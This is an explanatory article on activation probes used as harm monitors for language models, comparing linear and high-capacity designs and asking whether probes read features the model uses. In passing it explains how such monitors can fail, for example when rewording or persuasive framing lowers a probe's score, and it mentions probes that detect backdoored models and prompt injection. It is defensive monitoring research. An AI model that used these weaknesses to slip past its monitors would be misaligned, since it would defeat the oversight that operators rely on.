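# Do high-capacity activation probes used as harm monitors read features the model uses?

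## What is a harm probe, and what does it mean for a model to use a feature?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal state while the model processes the text. A harm probe is an activation probe that predicts whether the text is harmful. Developers use harm probes to monitor models in service. The probe scores requests and replies, and a high score can block a reply or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch people who want help with cyberattacks.

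An accurate probe is evidence that harmful and harmless texts produce different activations in the model. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that difference, for instance when it refuses a request.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write this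 as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. At any depth, then, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer. Because layers add and rarely erase, something that an early layer writes can stay in the stream to the end even if no later layer ever picks it up.

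A 200-token prompt produces 8,000 activations in a model with 40 layers, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which of them it reads. Kramár and colleagues use the activations for every token at one layer near the middle. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares reading only the last token of the user's instruction, where the model has processed the whole request, with reading only the last token before the reply begins.

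### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Training a probe starts with labelled examples. In the Gemini data, one harmful example is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", and a harmless one is a question about how attackers exploited a known software flaw in the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The builder runs each text through the model, saves the activations, and fits a classifier to predict the label from them, without changing the model's weights.

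The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For an activation h with d coordinates, its score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + c

A linear probe learns only the weights w and the constant c. A logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights and the constant so that this value is close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on harmless ones. When a linear probe reads many tokens, it averages the score over them. High-capacity probes replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, such as products of coordinates, hidden layers or attention over tokens.

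The monitor flags a text when σ(s) exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ lowers the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts flagged, but increases the share of harmful texts missed. Because almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore choose their threshold using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss.

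AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, so a fair comparison of two monitors often holds the false-alarm rate equal and counts the harmful texts each one catches. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. At those thresholds, their probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model, caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a second language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Mishra and colleagues treat the model's own refusals as another detector, and set each probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses.

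Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. The monitored model already computes the activations to produce its reply, so the only extra work is running the probe. Meta's Llama 2 13B has a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer needs 5,120 multiplications per token. A second model of the same size needs roughly one multiplication per weight, or 13 billion per token, which is about 2.5 million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference. Its probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using six orders of magnitude less computation. More elaborate probes also add little computation. The one on Beam has about 350,000 parameters, and with 64 simultaneous users it cut the model's output speed by 0.6%, though it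 needed one additional graphics processor.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if some probe can predict it from the model's activations. A model uses a feature if changing that property in the activations, and nothing else, changes the model's output in the way we would expect from the property.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses to the way the experiment works. The probe learns to map the activations of an already trained model to labels, and this step doesn't involve the model's original task. A high score therefore shows that the activations correlate with the labels, but not whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

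Models can encode information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense text. Guessing gives 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both versions. The researchers also tested artificial strings, inserting a letter at random into half of them. A probe could detect the letter well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

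Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses a property by removing that property from its activations. A linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting the directions that such probes relied on left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94% to 62%, but this overstated the effect because the deletion method also damaged other information. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the part-of-speech test with a more precise method, accuracy fell only to 87%, while deleting the same number of random directions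 barely lowered it. So BERT does use parts of speech for this task, though less than the original figures suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary test because the data were unavailable.

Whether a model uses a feature depends on the behaviour in question. In the BERT results above, the word to predict was visible in the input. When it was masked, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random deletions. This effect is small, but the same network did not show it when the word was visible. Similarly, a feature that marks a text as being about explosives could help a chat model continue the text with suitable vocabulary without influencing whether it refuses.

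Whether a model uses a feature can even depend on what counts as its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A property Z is either 0 or 1, and a model chooses between two answers. The first answer always gets a score of 0 and the second gets Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. If the model picks the answer with the higher score, it always gives the first, so Z has no effect on its choice, even though anyone who can see the second score can work out Z exactly. If the model instead samples its answer at random according to the scores, as chatbots commonly do, Z does affect the choice, because the model gives the second answer about 12% of the time when Z is 0 and about 27% when Z is 1.

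### A toy example with two signs

A small example makes the distinction exact for probes that compute more than a weighted sum. Suppose an activation holds two independent numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1. The value of a is +1 if a request concerns an attack and −1 if it concerns a security fix. The value of b is +1 if the user wants to carry out the attack or fix and −1 if the user wants to prevent it. A request is harmful exactly when the product ab is +1, meaning that the user wants to carry out an attack or prevent a fix. Two models share this activation and differ only in the output they compute from it, where +1 means a refusal.

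| Request | a | b | Label ab | Model 1 outputs a | Model 2 outputs ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out an attack | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Prevent an attack | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Install a fix | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Block a fix | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c. The two harmful requests score c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂), and the two harmless ones score c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are symmetric around c. Whichever pair is wider has one score above both scores of the other pair and one below both, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Ordinary training pushes both weights to zero, which gives 50% accuracy. Weights set by hand can get three of the four cases right by flagging only the top row, but that misses half of the harmful requests. A probe that also takes the product ab as an input needs only a positive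 weight on it to reach 100% accuracy.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an experiment with the same result. Each 64-dimensional vector had two such signs hidden in it and was labelled by whether they matched. Over five runs, a linear probe averaged 50.1% accuracy, and a probe with product terms scored 100% every time.

Both models in the table have identical activations, so every probe gives identical scores on both, but only Model 2 uses the label. Model 1 refuses every request about attacks, including requests to prevent one, and complies with requests to block security fixes. It uses a, one of the two numbers that determine the label, but changing b alone doesn't change its output. The product probe on Model 1 therefore reads one number that affects refusal and one that doesn't, and multiplies them itself.

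Linear probes can also find things that a model has no apparent use for. If some layer wrote ab into the stream as a third number, a linear probe could find it there even if no later layer read it. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raised this possibility for real models. An XOR is true when exactly one of two properties holds, which is the toy label with its sign reversed. Linear probes recovered XORs of unrelated properties in Llama 2 13B, and the experimenter said in the discussion that these XORs seemed useless. One commenter doubted that anybody could tell whether they were useless, since combining a property with the presence of the word "not" might help a model handle negation. Another, working with a different model, decoded the individual properties with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%. *Compressed Computation* (2025),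 which analyses a small artificial network, suggests that such by-products need not ruin linear probes, because reading out the XOR takes much larger weights than reading out a plain feature, and training usually penalises large weights.

### What a harm score might track

A harm probe could separate harmful from harmless texts in a test by using any of several signals, including the wording. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations encode which word is present. A harm probe could likewise respond to words such as "bomb" or "exploit". Rewording a request would then get it past the monitor, and a simple text filter might work as well as the probe without using the model.

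The score could instead carry a judgement, an assessment of the request that the model has formed from its topic, the act it calls for and the context. Or it could carry the plan, the model's tendency to refuse. Mishra and colleagues write the score as a mixture:

score = αJ + βP + noise

where J is the judgement, P rises with the probability that the model refuses, and α and β say how much each contributes. Nobody can recover α and β from the score alone, because the model forms its plan from the same request and so from many of the same features. In a well-trained model harmful requests are mostly the ones it refuses, which means that a probe dominated by either term does well on ordinary test data.

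The last candidate is an accidental feature of the dataset. The harmful and harmless examples often come from different collections, which may differ in length, style or source as well as in harm. Latent Guard, a monitor that Mishra and colleagues rebuilt, is trained for each model on 100 harmful requests that the model refused, from two collections of attack prompts, and 100 harmless requests that it answered, from two other collections. A classifier could fit those labels using the request's wording, the model's judgement of the request, its plan to refuse or answer, or the collection the request came from.

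An operator may want the probe to catch harmful requests when the model's refusal training fails. If the probe's score mostly tracks whether the model plans to refuse, a persuasive framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score, so both defences weaken together. Such a probe could still outperform the model's refusals by catching requests the model nearly refused, but it would miss harmful requests the model is entirely willing to answer. It would also flag harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. An operator who only wants a filter that takes little compute may care less about the source of the signal. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter's main job is detection, for which decodable information can be enough. Their example is a linear probe that detected the hidden behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 0.99, without showing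 how the behaviour worked.

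## How do probes with more capacity than a linear one work?

A product probe solves the toy example because it has a term for the one pair of numbers that matters. A real activation has thousands of coordinates and therefore millions of pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pairs matter, so high-capacity probes learn this from the labels. Their designs differ in which combinations of coordinates they allow and how many parameters they need.

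### Capacity and input span

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to enlarge a linear probe. One is to add capacity, which lets the probe fit more complicated functions of the same activations. The other is to widen its input span, which lets it read activations from more tokens or layers. The paper's probes detect statements that a model believes to be false, but the designs would work equally well with harm labels.

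Capacity and span can vary separately. The harm probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) have a wide span but little capacity, because they join the activations from all layers into one long vector per token and apply a linear probe to it. A neural network that reads one token at one layer has more capacity and a narrower span. Parameter counts don't separate the two, since widening the span also adds parameters. A linear probe on six layers of 4,096 numbers each has 24,577 parameters, about six times as many as on one layer, but its score is still a weighted sum.

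A probe that reads only the last token misses whatever the model's attention has not carried forward from earlier ones.

Reading more layers or using a more elaborate network may not improve a probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested both changes in probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. A linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.964 on one layer and 0.956 on three adjacent layers. A residual MLP, which is a more elaborate network, had 0.897 on one layer and 0.909 on three. Every probe trained with the same learning rate for ten epochs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

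### Hidden layers

The most familiar high-capacity probe is an MLP with one hidden layer:

s = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ projects the activation h onto a few hundred learned directions, one for each hidden unit, and b₁ shifts the results. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each hidden unit acts like a linear probe that outputs zero below a threshold. The weights w₂ and the constant b₂ then combine the units into a score.

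Two hidden units are enough for the toy example. One computes ReLU(a + b) and the other ReLU(−a − b). Their sum is 2 when a and b have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ, so subtracting 1 gives ab. With 256 hidden units and a 4,096-dimensional activation, W₁ has 1,048,576 weights and the whole probe has 1,049,089 parameters.

Several linear probes can do the same job if the monitor raises an alarm whenever any of them does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this design, with the score max(z₁, …, z_K) for K probes at the same layer. During training, a harmless token has to score below zero on every probe, while only one probe has to catch a harmful token. In the toy example, the probes a + b − 1 and −a − b − 1 suffice, and their maximum is the same function that the two hidden units computed. The paper's main nonlinear version uses 16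 such probes on top of a ReLU layer, with a penalty that keeps most of the layer's outputs at or near zero.

### Polynomials

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with products of coordinates. Their truncated polynomial classifier first averages the activations of all tokens in a prompt into one vector z. It then computes

s = c + w·z + (products of two coordinates) + (products of three) + …

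where every product has its own weight. They go up to products of five. Written out in full, this is hopelessly large. With 4,096 coordinates there are 8,390,656 distinct products of two, counting squares, and about 11.5 billion products of three.

The classifier therefore builds the term of each degree k from a small number R of learned directions:

term of degree k = λ₁(u₁·z)^k + λ₂(u₂·z)^k + … + λ_R(u_R·z)^k

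Each u is a vector with as many entries as z, each λ is a single number, and each degree has its own u's and λ's. Raising a projection to a power produces many products at once. For two coordinates, (u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² contains z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂. A single direction solves the toy example, since ½(a + b)² − 1 equals ab when a and b are ±1. Oldfield and colleagues set the rank, R, to 64. A quadratic term then takes 64 × 4,096 + 64 = 262,208 parameters, one thirty-second of the full number, and a term of degree five takes the same number. But the probe can only use interactions that 64 directions can express.

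This form is symmetric because each product uses the same direction k times. The more general version multiplies k different projections, such as (v₁·z)(v₂·z), and needs almost k times as many parameters. Some of these parameters are redundant because z₁z₂ = z₂z₁.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial probe one degree at a time. They fit an ordinary linear probe, freeze it, and train the quadratic term to correct its errors. They then freeze the quadratic term and train the cubic one, and so on. This makes each shortened version of the polynomial a working classifier, and the shortest is the original linear probe. When they trained all terms together, the shortened versions were unreliable.

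At run time the monitor can stop early. It computes the linear score first and adds the next term only while σ(s) lies between m and 1 − m, where m is a chosen margin. Suppose m = 0.2. A linear score of 3 gives σ(s) = 0.95, so the monitor stops. A linear score of 0.4 gives σ(s) = 0.60, so the monitor adds the quadratic term. If that term contributes 1.5, σ(s) rises to 0.87 and the monitor stops. Because most prompts are easy, the average compute per prompt can stay close to that of a linear probe. But more terms don't always improve the classification, and Oldfield and colleagues saw the same irregularity in their MLP probes.

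### Attention over tokens

A linear probe that averages over tokens gives each of them the same weight. An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

s = α₁(v·h₁) + … + α_T(v·h_T) + c, where α_t = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h_T))

Here h_t is the activation at token t, v scores each token's content, and q determines each token's weight. A pair of vectors v and q is called a head, and a probe can sum the outputs of several heads. A probe with one head and 4,096 coordinates has 8,193 parameters. If q is zero, all weights are equal and the probe is an averaged linear probe. EleutherAI, an open research group, adds a learned preference for early or late positions. If the preference for late positions is infinitely strong, the probe becomes a last-token probe.

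Since the weights depend on the activations, the score is no longer a fixed weighted sum of coordinates. But the extra capacity only affects how the probe combines tokens. With a single token, the weight is always 1, so the score is v·h + c and the probe fails the toy example just as a linear one does. Kramár and colleagues avoid this limit by passing every token through a shared MLP before the attention step.

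Attention probes include simpler probes as special cases, but that doesn't guarantee better results. In EleutherAI's tests on a range of text-classification datasets, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaged probes. On a second group of datasets, they were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe with the right settings can reproduce a last-token probe exactly.

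A different problem is that irrelevant tokens can dilute the score in long texts. If one token has v·h = 10 and q·h = 6, and both are 0 for every other token, the important token gets 67% of the weight in a 200-token prompt and the score is 6.7. In a 20,000-token prompt, it gets 2% and the score is 0.2, because thousands of irrelevant tokens each get a little weight. The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues replaces the weighted average with a maximum, so each head contributes the value of its highest-scoring token, whatever the length of the text. Another of their probes computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It builds on a simpler probe from McKenzie and colleagues, which weights the scores in each window equally.

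The probe on Reflection AI's Beam model first uses an MLP to reduce each token's 5,120 activation values to 64 features. A 5,120-by-64 matrix has 327,680 weights, which are probably most of the probe's parameters. Alfano and colleagues compared this probe with several designs that combine tokens differently, including an attention layer that keeps the latest 2,048 tokens in full and a running summary of all earlier ones.

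### Covariance pooling

Averaging also destroys information about which features occur together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (Dooms, Wang and Pearce, 2026) describes this problem in models trained on DNA. Some proteins bind to a strand of RNA only where a particular sequence sits inside a loop. Two strands can both contain the sequence and a loop, but with the sequence inside the loop in only one of them. If one feature marks the sequence and another marks the loop, the average activation can be the same for both strands.

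The smallest version has two tokens and two features:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Mean | Average of x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Sequence B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

In a harm monitor, x₁ might indicate a mention of a weapon, and x₂ might indicate a request for building instructions. In sequence A, the user asks how to build a weapon. In sequence B, the user mentions a weapon and then asks how to build a shed.

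Covariance pooling keeps the average products. If X is the table of activations, with one row per token and T rows in all, it computes

C = XᵀX / T

The entry of C in row i and column j is the average of x_i·x_j over the tokens, called a second moment. The off-diagonal entries (i ≠ j) are 0.5 for sequence A and 0 for sequence B.

Whether a probe averages before or after its nonlinear step affects which sequences it can distinguish. The polynomial classifier averages first, so sequences A and B give it identical inputs and it cannot separate them, however many terms it has. An MLP applied to each token before averaging can separate them with one hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which averages 0.5 over sequence A and 0 over sequence B. The difference may be smaller in a real language model, because the model's attention can write a combined feature into a later token, where it would still affect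 the average.

For 4,096 coordinates, C has as many distinct entries as the full quadratic term has products. Goodfire therefore projects the tokens first:

M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / T

L and R are learned matrices that reduce each token to k numbers, so M has only k² entries, which a linear probe takes as input. The name is slightly misleading because the formula doesn't subtract the mean first, as a true covariance would. On one small genomic task, the learned embeddings improved R², the share of variance explained, by 52.9% over averaging. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models to estimate from a model's reasoning whether its forecast will be correct.

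Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted the idea into the early-fusion covariance probe. At each token, it takes the activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, scales them to a common size and joins them into one vector. For a 4,096-dimensional model, that vector has 24,576 numbers. One learned matrix reduces it to 64 numbers for computing a mean, and a second reduces it to another 64 for computing a covariance, this time with the mean subtracted. In the example above, the off-diagonal covariances would be +0.25 and −0.25. "Early fusion" means that the probe joins the layers before applying these matrices, so it can multiply a feature from an early layer by one from a late layer.

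The probe mixes a small multiple of the identity matrix into the covariance matrix for stability, then takes the matrix square root, which stops a few large variances from dominating. It then computes 256 features of the form aᵀSb, where S is the resulting matrix and a and b are learned vectors. A linear classifier takes these features and the 64 means as input. Shuffling the token activations leaves the score unchanged, so word order has no direct effect.

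The covariance probe has 3,178,881 parameters for a 4,096-dimensional model, about half as many as six separate MLP probes of width 256 combined. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out examples from the dataset of falsehoods. Among probes that read one token at one layer, MLP probes averaged 0.956 and linear probes averaged 0.925. Much of the improvement probably comes from reading a wider span of activations, although the covariance probe also computes a different kind of function.

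### A transformer over tokens and layers

The axial probe, also from Hollinsworth and colleagues, is a small transformer. Its input is a grid of activations with one column for each token and one row for each of the same six layers. The probe reduces each activation to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that marks the layer. It then applies four blocks. Each block first applies attention across the tokens within each layer, with each token receiving information only from itself and earlier tokens. The block then applies a small MLP, attention across the layers at each token, and a second MLP. An extra row collects the result, and the probe computes its score from that row at the last token.

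The probe is called axial because it attends along one axis at a time, which reduces computation. For 200 tokens and six layers, attention between all pairs of the 1,200 grid cells would take 1,440,000 comparisons per block, while attending along tokens and layers separately takes 247,200. Information from any earlier cell can still reach the final score in a few steps, so the probe can combine features from different tokens and different layers. Covariance pooling can't do this directly, because it only multiplies features of the same token.

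These are the parameter counts for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations:

| Probe or term | Activations it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one layer | 4,097 |
| Attention probe, one head | one layer, many tokens | 8,193 |
| Symmetric quadratic term, rank 64 | one layer | 262,208 |
| MLP, width 256 | one layer | 1,049,089 |
| Polynomial of degree five, rank 64 | one layer, averaged over tokens | 1,052,929 |
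| Early-fusion covariance probe | six layers, many tokens | 3,178,881 |
| Axial probe | six layers, many tokens | 7,347,969 |
| Full quadratic term | one layer | 8,390,656 |

The full quadratic term has the most parameters but is far from the most flexible, because it can only compute weighted sums of products of two coordinates. The axial probe can fit functions that no quadratic can match. A probe that flexible may compute an answer that the model never computed.

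### The affine-invariance theorem

Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* offers a principled reason to prefer one probe design over others, based on the fact that a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If you rotate a model's final activations and adjust its output matrix to compensate, every output stays the same. A probe that worked before the rotation should have an equivalent afterwards.

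They first show which changes of coordinates matter. Suppose that two models give identical scores to every possible output on every input. Under mild conditions, their final activations h and h′ then satisfy

h′ = Ah + b

with an invertible matrix A and a fixed vector b. This is an affine change of coordinates, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift. The main condition is that the activations and the output weights each span all available dimensions.

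The theorem requires a family of probes to be stable and to be a finite-dimensional linear family. A family is stable if, after any affine change, some probe in the family can reproduce the scores that any given probe gave before it. A family is finite-dimensional and linear if it consists of all weighted sums of a finite list of functions. If a family of continuous functions meets both requirements and contains more than the zero function, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree one, and full quadratic probes are the family of degree two.

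The proof rules out everything else in stages:

1. Stability under shifts means that the family contains f(x + t) whenever it contains f(x). It therefore contains the difference between the two divided by t, and in the limit it contains the derivatives of f.
2. A finite-dimensional family that contains all its derivatives can only be made of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, such as x²e^(3x).
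3. Stretching the coordinates turns e^(3x) into e^(6x), e^(9x) and so on. These are infinitely many independent functions, which a finite-dimensional family has no room for, so only polynomials remain.
4. Changes of coordinates generate every polynomial of the highest degree from any single one. For example, x₁² yields (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and their difference is 4x₁x₂. Derivatives supply the lower degrees.

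The theorem covers only probe families that are both linear and stable under affine changes. An MLP probe of width 256 is stable, because its first layer can absorb A and b. It falls outside the theorem only because the sum of two such probes usually needs 512 hidden units, so these probes don't form a linear family. Low-rank polynomials don't form a linear family either, but a rank-64 quadratic with a full linear term keeps its rank under any affine change. The stability requirement does exclude a probe restricted to a few chosen products of coordinates. In a regression test with 20 random changes of coordinates, a full quadratic reproduced its scores to about eleven decimal places, while a probe limited to 50 products chosen in the old coordinates did far worse than a constant prediction.

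Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the last layer, but harm monitors usually read layers closer to the middle. They note that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify different probes.

The paper's most striking experiment on real text concerns subject-verb agreement. The label is positive when the subject and verb are both singular or both plural, so it depends on the product of their grammatical numbers. For three small Pythia language models, 30 linear probes for grammatical properties were trained and applied to both words, giving 60 scores per pair. A linear classifier on these scores had AUROCs between 0.733 and 0.755. Adding one product of two learned projections raised them to between 0.901 and 0.955, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points. A full quadratic on the same scores includes every such one-product classifier, but it overfitted the training data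 and reached only 0.819 to 0.872. Probes on the raw activations did worse than the one-product classifier by 20 to 32 points, so the gain depended on first reducing the activations to 60 useful numbers.

The theorem is about stability and is irrelevant to whether a model uses what a probe reads. In the agreement experiment, for example, each pair combined a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, to stop the probe from recognising sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together, and only the classifier compared them.

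### Attribution to neurons

Polynomial probes have another attraction, which is that their scores split exactly into parts. For a quadratic term, the contribution of coordinates i and j to the score is

c_ij = 2(λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ_R u_Rᵢ u_Rⱼ) z_i z_j

where u_rᵢ is the i-th number in direction u_r. Oldfield and colleagues call the coordinates neurons and present this as a built-in explanation that MLP probes lack. They applied it to a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb, using Google's Gemma 3 27B. The total score was 18.11. The strongest pairs, neuron 4830 with neurons 2483 and 4916, contributed 0.005 each, and neuron 4830 with neuron 1960 contributed −0.002. With more than 12 million pairs, no single one explains much, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are hard for people to interpret.

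Even a clear attribution would describe only the probe. The formula contains the probe's weights and the activation, but nothing from the later layers that turn the activation into a reply. In the toy example, the attribution assigns the product probe's whole score to the pair a and b for both models, although only Model 2 uses their product.

The attribution also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the toy activation to the coordinates p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2, the formula for the score becomes (p² − q²)/2, which contains no product of p and q. The pair's contribution drops to zero, although the probe gives every request the same score as before.

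## How well do these probes detect harmful content?

High-capacity probes usually detect slightly more harmful content than a well-trained linear probe on the same activations. The gap is often about one percentage point and can nearly vanish when both probes read a better layer. A probe's training data and its method of combining tokens often matter much more. According to a comparison by Alfano and colleagues, Google's and OpenAI's probes pass each token through an MLP and combine tokens with attention, while Anthropic's probe is linear and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens.

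### What capacity adds on the same activations

Oldfield and colleagues compared probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many attempts to get past safety training. It has about 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. Every probe received the same input, the average activation over a prompt's tokens at one layer. The results are F1 scores in percent, where F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), P is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

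| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B base | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, degree five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |
| Polynomial minus linear | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

The polynomial probe outperformed the linear one on all four models, by at most 1.35 points. It outperformed an MLP of about the same size by 0.09 to 0.71 points.

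The paper also reports much larger gains on single categories of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial probe was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on social stereotypes and on private information about individuals. It was up to 6 points more accurate than one type of MLP on some categories. These figures come from layer 40, where the linear probe had an overall F1 of 86.9. At layer 32, where validation results were better, the linear probe had an F1 of 88.0.

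Choosing a better layer can help as much as adding capacity. For Llama 3.2 3B, the table shows results at layer 16. In a wider search, both probes did best on the validation data at layer 12. At that layer, the linear probe's test score rose to 84.62, which is higher than the polynomial probe's score at layer 16. The polynomial probe's lead shrank to 0.16 points.

Some of the advantage of high-capacity probes also disappeared on new data. On Qwen, the MLP led the linear probe by 1.8 points on prompts held back from the training collection, but trailed it by 0.05 points on the separate test set. The MLP had probably learned patterns specific to the training collection. However, the polynomial probe for Gemma beat the linear probe on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. It caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and flagged 8.0% of the non-toxic ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged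 12.5%. Since the polynomial probe made fewer errors of both kinds, a different threshold alone can't explain its lead.

A poorly trained linear probe can make extra capacity look far more useful than it is. On 12 public classification datasets, Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.975 for their attention probe and 0.814 for their linear probe. But logistic regression, another linear probe, had reached 0.944 on the same datasets in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training settings that suited probes with at least 10 or 100 times more parameters. Compared with logistic regression, the attention probe's advantage falls from 0.161 to 0.031.

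*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports results for a six-layer MLP probe but no linear baseline. The probe reads the last token at the final layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The paper gives its size as 12.6 million parameters, although the layers it lists add up to about 13.9 million. On three safety datasets, the probe had an F1 of 99.1% (WildJailbreak), 82.7% (BeaverTails) and 83.5% (AEGIS 2.0). The WildJailbreak figure covers only plain requests, because the test left out the dataset's adversarial prompts.

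Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model holds safety information in linearly separable form, meaning that a linear probe could separate harmful content from harmless content. Their experiment doesn't test this, because a nonlinear probe can succeed where linear probes fail. An MLP solves the toy example with two signs, for instance, where every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Even the MLP missed 19% of the harmful examples on BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0. The conclusion could still be roughly right, since linear probes come close to MLPs on WildGuardMix.

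Linear probes can do well with little training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) trained linear probes on 600 prompts and the replies of six chat models. The probes averaged the activations over each reply and predicted whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, would label the exchange unsafe. Their AUROC was 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on ToxicChat. A more flexible probe could therefore raise AUROC by at most 0.035 on BeaverTails and 0.114 on ToxicChat.

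### Long texts

The largest failures occurred when probes trained on short prompts were tested on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They tested the probes on cyberattack requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates in percent.

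| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Attention in sliding windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Attention, with long training data | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

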